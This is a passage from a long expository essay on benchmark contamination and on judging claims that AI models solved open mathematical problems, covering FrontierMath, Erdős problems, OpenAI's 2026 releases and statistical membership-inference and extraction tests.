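Testers can also give a solution away by testing. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 255 papers that had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and estimated that researchers had exposed these models to about 4.7 million items from 263 test sets within a year. Many had pasted test questions into ChatGPT when OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed there. The estimate counts items that OpenAI could have used, whether or not it did.

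In February the First Proof authors switched off data sharing for training, but they knew that Google would still keep their chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. By their reading of the terms, OpenAI could keep a chat for longer if it unlinked the chat from the user, and Google could keep a chat for up to three years if its staff had reviewed it. Zero data retention prevents this storage if the company honours it. Outsiders can't verify that, but a promise about specific messages is easier to rely on than a general assurance about trillions of tokens, and a log or an employee could expose a breach.

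First Proof limits the damage further by using each batch of problems only once. After a test, the problems have already been on the companies' servers, so the organisers publish everything. Anyone can then check the questions, the answers and the grading, but the batch is no longer safe for testing later models.

### Private benchmarks and a developer's access

A benchmark that stays private can be reused as long as model developers don't have the answers. FrontierMath, the collection behind the disputed o3 score, only partly meets that condition. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them, which Epoch AI held back. In a discussion under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI mentioned a verbal agreement that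 OpenAI would not use the material to train models, and one reader advised getting it in writing.

A developer that keeps such an agreement can still use its access to test successive versions of a model on the problems and release the one that does best, or to find topics the model does badly on and train on similar material. The answers would not enter the training data, but the score would overstate how well the model does on problems its developer has never seen. Abouzaid and colleagues pointed out in February that FrontierMath also lends itself to direct training, because each answer is a number or formula that a program can check.

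Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the problems for mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update to the benchmark that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The benchmark now has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the rest. With First Proof, any mathematician can read a problem and its grading the day the results come out.

The 50 problems that OpenAI did not have allow a direct check of whether access raised a model's score. If it did, the model should do better on the 250 problems OpenAI could see than on the other 50, as long as the two sets are equally hard. For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points, so the comparison would detect wholesale memorization but could easily miss a smaller advantage.

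## Announced discoveries and the records behind them

When a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, the developer cannot have had access to the solution beforehand, which was the worry about FrontierMath, unless the problem had already been solved, as occasionally happens. Even if the problem was open, the announcement resembles a medical case report, an account of a single patient who recovered. A case report can establish that something happens, but not how often, and it is usually weak evidence about the cause. Similarly, a computer can check that a mathematical proof is correct, but the check does not show where the ideas came from.

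### Erdős problems that already had solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and since 2023 Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has been collecting them on a website. In October 2025 researchers used GPT-5 to search the literature and found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. "Open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about.

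GPT-5 had been useful, but only in finding solutions that were already published. Critics could refute the claim of discovery without seeing any training data, because they needed only one older paper for each problem. The episode also shows that a claim of discovery relies on the auxiliary assumption that nobody has already solved the problem, which can be wrong. In January 2026 Storyboard18, an Indian news site, reported that independent assessments credited AI systems with autonomous progress on some Erdős problems and with finding earlier research on others.

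The assumption that a problem has no published solution is safer when more people have looked for one. Suppose a solution has been published, and each specialist who works on the problem has a 5% chance of finding it. If two specialists have tried, the chance that both missed it is about 90%. If a hundred have tried, the chance that all of them missed it is 0.6%. The real figure is higher, because the searches aren't independent and all hundred specialists may neglect the same neighbouring field. Even so, an overlooked solution is far less likely for a famous problem than for one that few people remember.

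Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems AI solved early on were obscure until the Erdős Problems website popularised them, and had solutions that only slightly modified well-known techniques. They contrast these with three famous problems, including the unit distance problem, on which mathematicians had published many papers and partial results.

Even when experts have long searched for a proof without success, every part of it may already be in the literature. The mathematician Terence Tao therefore treats the contamination of a problem by earlier literature as a matter of degree. At one end, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They warn that even a famously difficult problem may need only a small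 tweak that everybody had missed. Decades of failed attempts make it improbable that the model reproduced an existing solution, but they can't distinguish a small tweak from a large new idea, since experts could have missed either.

### Three famous problems

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. For any δ > 0, it would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the conjecture, meaning that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large values of *n* for which some arrangement has more than *n*^(1+δ) such pairs.

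The proof took 18 pages, but the later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), this was mainly because the argument uses a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. The paper could cite that theorem, but the Lean version had to prove it from scratch. Like most good proofs, this one relies on a great deal of older mathematics. The model could have contributed the idea of applying that mathematics to this problem and the argument that makes the application work.

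OpenAI disclosed little about how the model found that argument. The rewritten summary of its reasoning cannot replace a record of abandoned attempts. A month later, a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians published guidelines for AI in mathematics. Scientific American listed disclosure of AI use among the group's most important demands.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomials to send points to other points. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic researcher who later worked with Buckmaster on fluids, presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions. He said it was found using Claude Fable 5, an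 Anthropic model.

Anyone can check such a counterexample by calculation. That makes an overlooked published solution even less likely than usual, because an author who had published this map as a counterexample would have convinced readers quickly. The map could have appeared for another purpose, but somebody would still have had to notice what it refuted. The weak point is the word "using", which could describe a single prompt or weeks of an expert steering the search. Adamczewski and Bloom, who cite this result among others, say of such projects generally that nobody has published the prompts and interactions behind them, and that the users were probably mathematically sophisticated.

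The zeros of the zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of them, except some well-understood ones, have real part ½. Before October 2026, mathematicians could not rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width along the edge of the region where they might lie. That month OpenAI published a 199-page proof, also in Lean, that none of these zeros has a real part above ⅞. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the proof develops a new sieve (a method for filtering numbers by their prime factors) and that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. The paper also quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving this result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

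If that description is right, the proof combines known methods, but in a way that specialists had not thought possible. Critics who call this recombination and enthusiasts who call it reasoning are both correct. OpenAI says the result did not come from its standard procedure, so the figures in the same release for a typical result don't show how much effort or help this one took.

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November, weeks after the October paper became public. Anyone who credits the model with the whole argument therefore needs to say whether that paper was in its training data, prompt or search results.

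### OpenAI's release of October 2026

The October proof was part of a much larger release. OpenAI began training the internal model behind it on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

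AGMAI collected more than 600 replies from mathematicians before it issued recommendations on 29 September. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result. It asks companies that release many results at once to also explain how they chose the problems and report how many others of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. It also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use.

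OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of errors. Leech and colleagues examined the release that week. They counted another 14 manuscripts that had needed repairs and found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results.

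Of Mossel's four pitfalls, OpenAI has best addressed the missing record of failed attempts. It said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore solved or advanced about 9% of them. OpenAI classifies only 63% of those 372 results as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement implied a rate of 45%. The rates need not conflict, because the earlier problems may have been easier, but a success rate means little without knowing how the problems were chosen.

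Mossel also wanted to know what people could have achieved without AI. When many mathematicians have tried to solve a problem for decades, their failure is a rough answer. The lack of a solution to an obscure problem is less informative, because a good specialist might have solved it in a month if anyone had asked.

Human help is harder to assess. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt, according to the Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate that this costs very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which is too little to pay for anything like the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

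Staff probably did not guide the typical search from hour to hour. But even a single prompt can contain more than the problem, and some prompts in the Navier–Stokes project included the solution to a related one. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's attempts. It calls these summaries reasoning traces, a label that Leech and colleagues consider spurious for such compressed text. Unless the ten results were chosen at random, they are a poor guide to the other 362.

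The release leaves two pitfalls unresolved. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment, even with the ten published prompts, because the model was unreleased. Its training data also stayed secret, and outsiders can infer from the 28 August start of training only that the data could have included almost anything written before then.

The next day, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained about many of these gaps in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), writing that outsiders knew nothing about the model's architecture, training or failure rate. The figure of 4,000 problems addresses part of this complaint. His objection about training is more serious. He suggested that the system might be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) in a field where computers can check the answers. If OpenAI had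 trained the model on millions of machine-made proofs, the model would have had a lot of practice at this kind of task. Its solution to an open problem still wouldn't be a copy, but these proofs would be weaker evidence that it can reason about matters no program can check.

A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that verifying a result does not establish how it was produced. The proof has a Lean certificate. For many optimisation problems, finding the best answer appears to take impossibly long, so programs compute approximations instead. The conjecture implies that for a whole class of these problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is also too hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the first reactions of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her.

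Moshkovitz found the manuscript impossible to read without AI help. She had to ask Astra to assemble a reasonable statement of what one central component does from claims scattered throughout the paper. The proof relies on a new way of encoding information, which she called "some alien craziness" and which resembled neither of the two standard codes she compared it with. Few people are more likely to recognise a borrowed construction, so her surprise is evidence that the model did not copy this one. But she also found the citations often irrelevant and confusing, and said the manuscript used earlier work without explaining why that work still applied despite known impossibility results. These were her impressions from the first evening. Specialists may need months to trace where each step came from, though confirming that the theorem is true need not take that long.

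### Credit for the Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI released another computer-checked proof, this time about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The model proved that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize Problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported for the committee that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

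AGMAI had addressed this a month before. It asked companies to scour the literature for related ideas and to cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model had discovered the ideas independently. The rule is sensible because it assigns credit without requiring anyone to establish how the model got the idea. For the same reason, a company that adds a citation under the rule is not admitting that the model retrieved the idea.

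Missing credit still distorts the evidence about reasoning, because readers will attribute a step to the model if they see no other source for it. Howlett had reported a similar complaint about the August results. The committee's finding narrows the claim to test about the Yang–Mills proof to the steps that lead from the earlier work to the theorem. The earlier work had not completed the proof, so the finding does not show that the model only retrieved it.

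### Tao's four shortcomings

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, before the October release, Tao said that evidence of this kind had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom summarise his four objections:

1. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate.
2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
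3. It is unclear how far human mathematicians guided the work.
4. It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and hence in the training data.

Tao's list overlaps heavily with Mossel's, although Tao questions the quality of the evidence and not whether the claims are scientific. His main addition is cost. OpenAI said its ten August results cost $2,000, according to the Forbes report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*. If that covers only the successful runs, the real cost per result could be many times higher.

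Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth shortcoming, that companies don't test different models on the same problems. They designed a benchmark to deal with all five.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so the grading is not open to dispute. It gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs and read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier, but it has no internet access or human help.

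Epoch AI published the first results in September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the testers didn't count it because they later calculated that the attempt had cost $405 at the model's actual prices.

With so few successes, the score is imprecise. A model that solves anywhere from 0.4% to 10% of such problems could plausibly have solved two of the 68. From the scores alone, Astra's lead of two problems could also be luck. But Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved the same two problems very reliably.

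| Problem | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A model as good as Astra at problems 74 and 126 would rarely have failed at both, so the other four models' scores of zero are more informative than they look. Reaching the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total. The record also includes 172 failed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures.

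Repeated attempts also give some evidence about retrieval, since a model that had stored one solution should keep giving the same argument. After a first, superficial examination, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also contained three. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same, which could be because Astra drew on a single source or because the problem has one natural approach.

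Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every choice of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be. With powers of two it is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction reduced this to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ, and Erdős conjectured that it could not fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ if *n* is large enough.

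Astra's result on problem 74 also contradicted what mathematicians had expected. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that certain infinite networks exist, and Astra proved that, under strict enough conditions, they don't. A model that repeated the opinions in its training data would have tried to prove the wrong statement in both cases, as it would have with the unit distance conjecture. This is evidence against the crudest kind of retrieval, but it doesn't show how many of the techniques in the disproofs were standard.

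Epoch AI has published transcripts for some of its own successful attempts, with the model's reasoning and the code it ran. Specialists can search these for where the decisive idea appears, which they can't do for most of OpenAI's October results.

### Why open problems do not fix contamination

Adamczewski and Bloom say that their controlled conditions deal with every shortcoming except contamination. A fixed budget and a published list of problems don't change what a model has read. To guard against contamination, Adamczewski and Bloom rely on open problems, which have no complete solution in the literature for a model to reproduce. This can fail if a problem believed to be open has already been solved, as the October 2025 episode shows, but Bloom deliberately chose mostly problems that many mathematicians had studied.

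Solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. The benchmark also gives the model papers to draw on. A success is therefore strong evidence that the model did not reproduce a finished solution, but much weaker evidence that it did not lightly adapt a nearly finished one.

The protection also weakens as problems are solved. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's October release had solved many of them at once. This is consistent with Astra's score of 3% in September, because OpenAI used a different model and didn't have the benchmark's limit of $300 per problem. The solutions also didn't all have to be in Lean. That requirement can be a large handicap, as the unit distance proof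 shows with its 1.2 million lines.

Those solutions are now public, and later models may learn them. Epoch AI can leave out every problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. But those will be the problems that every earlier attempt failed to solve, so a better model could score lower on them than Astra did on the full list. Failures will still be informative, because having seen a solution should not make a problem harder. A new model that fails on a problem Astra solved is presumably weaker, at least at this task.

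As of 29 October, the latest published cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before the first of the solutions appeared. For those models, the safeguard holds if the developers' dates are right and the later stages of training included no newer text. To check this without relying on the developers, outsiders have to look for traces of the text in the model's behaviour.

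## Statistical tests for whether a text was in the training data

Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so a text with an unusually high probability may have been in the training data. But models also assign high probability to clichés, familiar facts and clear prose that were absent from their training data. Testers therefore need to estimate how probable the text would have been if the model had not been trained on it, and many published tests have failed because they got this estimate wrong.

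### Shuffling a benchmark

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled copies. The order of the questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not assign the published order an unusually high probability. A model that was trained on the file may have learned that a question about volcanoes follows one about tax law, and will then assign the published order a higher probability.

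Three questions have six possible orders, so by luck alone the published order would be the most probable one time in six. A real benchmark has far too many orders to try them all. The tester instead shuffles the file *m* times at random and counts the number of shuffled versions, *b*, that the model finds more probable than the original. The p-value, which is the probability of so high a rank if the model never saw the file, is

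*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If the published order beats all of 99 shuffles, *p* is 1%. Reaching one in a billion this way would take about a billion shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. They cut the file into shards (runs of consecutive questions) and calculated for each shard

*s* = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders).

If the model never saw the file, these differences should average about zero. Suppose four shards give differences of 3, 1, 4 and 2. Their mean is 2.5 with a standard error of 0.65, and a t-test gives a *p*-value of about 1.5%.

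To check the method, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets. The faster version of the method detected all seven sets that occurred ten or more times, with p-values below one in ten billion, and missed the three that occurred once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

Tests of four public models, including LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks showed little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. With about 30 tests, there is about a 3% chance that at least one would give a p-value that low even without contamination, so this result is only weak evidence.

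The test can also produce false alarms if the order isn't arbitrary, for instance when the questions in a file are numbered. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of the 57 files in MMLU because the test flagged them even for models that could not have trained on them.

A negative result rules out very little, because the test cannot detect questions that appeared in the corpus reordered, reworded or one at a time, as when researchers paste them into a chat. The test also does not apply to a single proof, which has no arbitrary order to shuffle. It requires the model's probability for text that the tester supplies, so it cannot be used on services that return only answers.

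### Membership inference on single texts

Most membership inference attacks work on a single text. The simplest uses the model's loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token. It classifies the text as seen if the loss is below a threshold. Another attack, Min-K%, uses only the least probable tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, whereas training should have made even the rare words of a seen text more predictable. In a story about a fair, for example, the tester would learn more from the name of the village than from the word "the".

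WikiMIA, a popular test collection, used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as seen texts and pages from after the start of 2023 as unseen ones. The best published attack recognised 43.2% of the seen texts at a 5% false-positive rate. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, recognised 94.7% at the same rate with a classifier that counted words and did not use a language model. Looking only for dates in the text was enough to recognise 52.3%.

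The pages differed in date, so an attack could succeed by telling old pages from new ones. Without consulting a model, Das and colleagues beat the best published attacks on all eight collections they examined. In two of these, the problem was differences in how researchers had gathered the seen and unseen texts, rather than dates. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) likewise reports strong differences between the two groups in all six collections it covers. Narrowing the gap in dates helps but may not remove the problem. In March 2023, GPT-4 came out and a conference had its deadline. Research papers from that month were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term from the conference's template.

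*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the open Pythia models to make the groups of seen and unseen texts comparable. Pythia's developers published the training data, the shuffled order in which the models read it, and copies of the models saved during training. For a copy saved partway through, the text before that point is seen and the text after it is unseen, so the split is random. Word-based classifiers could not tell the two groups apart, and neither could the attacks. Six attacks on five models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, ranked a seen text above an unseen one between 48.7% and 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

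*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for such weak results. A model trained on a huge corpus in a single pass may retain little trace of any one text, and texts in the training data may share so many phrases with texts outside it that the two are hard to tell apart.

An attack that uses much more computation does better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to measure how the text affects the loss. When the models under attack had been trained on each text once, the attack ranked the seen text above the unseen one in 55% to 70% of pairs. The figure was 55% for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Repetition makes detection easier.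 When the researchers trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the figure rose from 62% to 74%.

Even 70% is far too low to establish whether Miller's paper was in Astra's training data. An outsider also could not run this attack on Astra, because it requires training many similar models on similar data.

### Adding up weak signals across a benchmark

A signal too weak to show whether one question was in the training data may still show up in the average over a thousand questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods that work on whole datasets, using 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the 335 cases where the training data was known, the methods gave the right answer 201 times, or 60%.

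LLM Dataset Inference combines several membership scores and tests whether they indicate membership more strongly for a suspect set than for a comparison set the model was not trained on. It worked well when the two sets were closely matched. But it wrongly indicated that three OLMo 2 models had trained on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. The comparison sets were the benchmarks' test questions, which may differ from the training questions in difficulty or style. The method also failed to detect that any of the seven medical models tested had trained on a medical exam's training questions.

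Zarzecki and colleagues also applied the method to models whose training data is largely undisclosed. It flagged GSM8K's training questions as training data for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not for Gemma 3, and the researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma on them. That inference is weak because the method often missed known training data elsewhere. The positive results, if correct, suggest that the models were trained on this type of problem, which affects what their scores on GSM-Symbolic can show. They are not evidence of cheating, because those questions were published for training.

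A negative result means little unless the test could have detected the contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the smallest detectable share of seen questions, α:

α ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

Here *m* is the number of questions, and *e* is how much higher the average seen question scores than the average unseen one, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. The constant allows for 5% false positives and an 80% chance of detection. If *e* is 1, a tester with 1,000 questions can detect contamination when the model has seen at least about 8% of them. With the 68 conjectures of FrontierMath Erdős, the smallest detectable share is 30%, and with the ten problems of a First Proof batch it is 79%.

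These figures are optimistic. When Shihab and colleagues tested samples of the size the formula recommends, the chance of detection was clearly below 80% in all nine set-ups that passed their checks. They got better results by simulating the whole test in advance. But both the formula and the simulation require examples of questions that the model did and didn't see in training, which outsiders generally don't have for a closed model.

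### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

Some researchers have proposed that authors who suspect a developer of training on their work could use membership inference as evidence in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that it cannot serve this purpose, however good the attacks become. A judge would need to know how often the test gives a positive result when the developer did not use the text. Measuring that directly would require retraining the same model many times without the text, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money.

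The usual substitute is to run the test on texts that the model cannot have seen. Newer texts, such as those used in WikiMIA, differ in date from the texts being tested. Texts from just before and just after the training cutoff are more alike, but we can't learn anything about older texts by comparing them, and developers' stated cutoffs may be inexact. Unpublished drafts of the same text seem to be a better comparison, because the author could have published any of them.

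Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to show how comparing a published text with its drafts can give a false positive. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from a corpus and trains a model on the rest. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the Leo Osborne version, because the corpus contains reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained the model on the books.

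Comparing the probabilities Astra assigns to Miller's published sentences and to paraphrases of them also can't establish that his paper was in the training data, since later papers may have quoted him. This matters less for a claim of reasoning than for a copyright suit, because if Astra learned Miller's argument from someone else's summary, it still didn't have to work out the argument itself. But a published sentence may also be more probable simply because it is better written than the paraphrase, which would produce a false positive.

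Authors can avoid the problem by randomizing part of a text before they publish it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article. The newspaper can then test whether a model assigns that number a higher probability than 999 other random numbers. If the model never trained on the number, the chance of this is one in 1,000. The test requires no retraining because the newspaper knows how it picked the number.

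*DyePack* applies this idea to benchmarks and does not require token probabilities. It plants marked items with randomly chosen answers among the real questions. A simplified version might include ten questions with no right answer, each with one of four options picked at random as the official answer. A model that had never seen the answer key would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all ten. The organisers of a future test could use this method, but it cannot help with texts already published without such marks.

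### Matched comparisons for word-for-word extraction

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction, in which a model reproduces a long passage word for word from a short prompt, as evidence that the text was in the training data. A model that had not seen the passage would be very unlikely to produce the exact wording by luck, because there are so many plausible ways to continue the prompt. Fascendini and colleagues used a test of this kind when they asked models to complete riddles.

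The required passage length depends on how predictable the passage is and on the prompt. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier method that takes a sentence and searches for a shorter prompt that makes a model produce it. On Llama 2 13B, the method worked for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model was trained.

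Their remedy is to run the same procedure on comparable text that was not in the model's training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that were in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open-data model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the real one.

| Length of ending | Seen passages reproduced | False-positive rate from unseen passages |
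|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The model thus reproduced unseen 10-token endings about 24% as often as seen ones. A researcher who tested only the seen passages would have attributed the full 7.54% reproduction rate to memory, although prediction alone could account for about a quarter of it. With 50-token endings, the false-positive rate is close to zero and comes from a single match, a passage that turned out to be in the training data.

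The seen and unseen passages still differ in date, though by much less than in WikiMIA. A model may find newer topics harder to predict, which would make the false-positive rate look too low. That could affect the 10-token comparison, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one at 50 tokens.

The researchers also used the probability of each continuation, which is more informative than whether the model's first choice matches. They accept a passage as memorized only if it scores higher than nearly all the unseen passages. The p-value is calculated as in the order test, with unseen passages in place of shuffled files. With 5,000 unseen passages, the lowest false-positive rate they can certify is about 0.02%.

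A test for whole books compared four titles from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. After quotations from older works were removed, the highest-scoring passage in the later book set the threshold for the earlier one. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. The threshold was measured and has no certified error rate, but many passages exceeded it by a factor of 100,000 or more.

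Someone who could only read the model's answers would miss much of this memory. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, and a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to see a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. With 100,000 attempts at each passage, a tester could expect to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data, but the researchers found effectively no evidence that the model had memorized it. A negative result is therefore no evidence that a model never saw a text.

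### From exposure to retrieval

A sound positive result shows that the model trained on the text or a close copy, but not that it used the text to answer a question. Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which including one copy of a benchmark in the training data barely affected the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved most of the altered riddles even though it could recite many of the originals. Checking whether a model retrieved its answer still requires a test with altered problems.

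Negative results are weakest as evidence against the kinds of exposure that critics worry about most. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on a set of reading questions, using four copies of each in different forms, and measured how much more familiar these questions became to the model than ones they had held back. On a common scale, the effect was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with the words shuffled. When the model saw only the answers, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The amount of text varied between forms, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable.

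The models in dispute are probably harder to test than this small one. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed that most detection methods can perform little better than chance even when a reasoning model was trained on the test questions.

Suppose Epoch AI tests a new model on the Erdős problems, and the developer says its training data ends in June 2026. If the model can continue a page of one of OpenAI's October manuscripts word for word, some stage of its training almost certainly included text from after that date, and solving the problem in that manuscript no longer counts as solving an open problem. If it can't, it may still have learned the proof from a semantic duplicate, such as a reworded summary. Someone would have to search the training corpus to find one.

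## Models whose training data can be searched

Anyone can search an open-data model's corpus for copies of test questions, but when the training data is secret, researchers have to argue from the model's behaviour. In 2025 they disagreed about why Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on a public mathematics test even after further training that rewarded its answers at random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the rise mainly to contamination, meaning that the test was in the training data, because random rewards brought little or no gain on newly generated calculations. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination isn't necessary, because a model can be good at a kind of problem without having seen the test. Searching Qwen's training data could show whether it included the test, but Alibaba hasn't published the data.

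The Allen Institute for AI has published the data for its Olmo 3 models, including a pretraining corpus of about 6 trillion tokens (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Searching that much text takes a lot of storage and computing. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that an index of the pretraining data fills 52 terabytes and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the institute's earlier OLMo 2 models to check membership inference against known answers, and *LUMOS* (2026) uses them to sort test questions into seen and unseen ones.

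### Word-for-word matches

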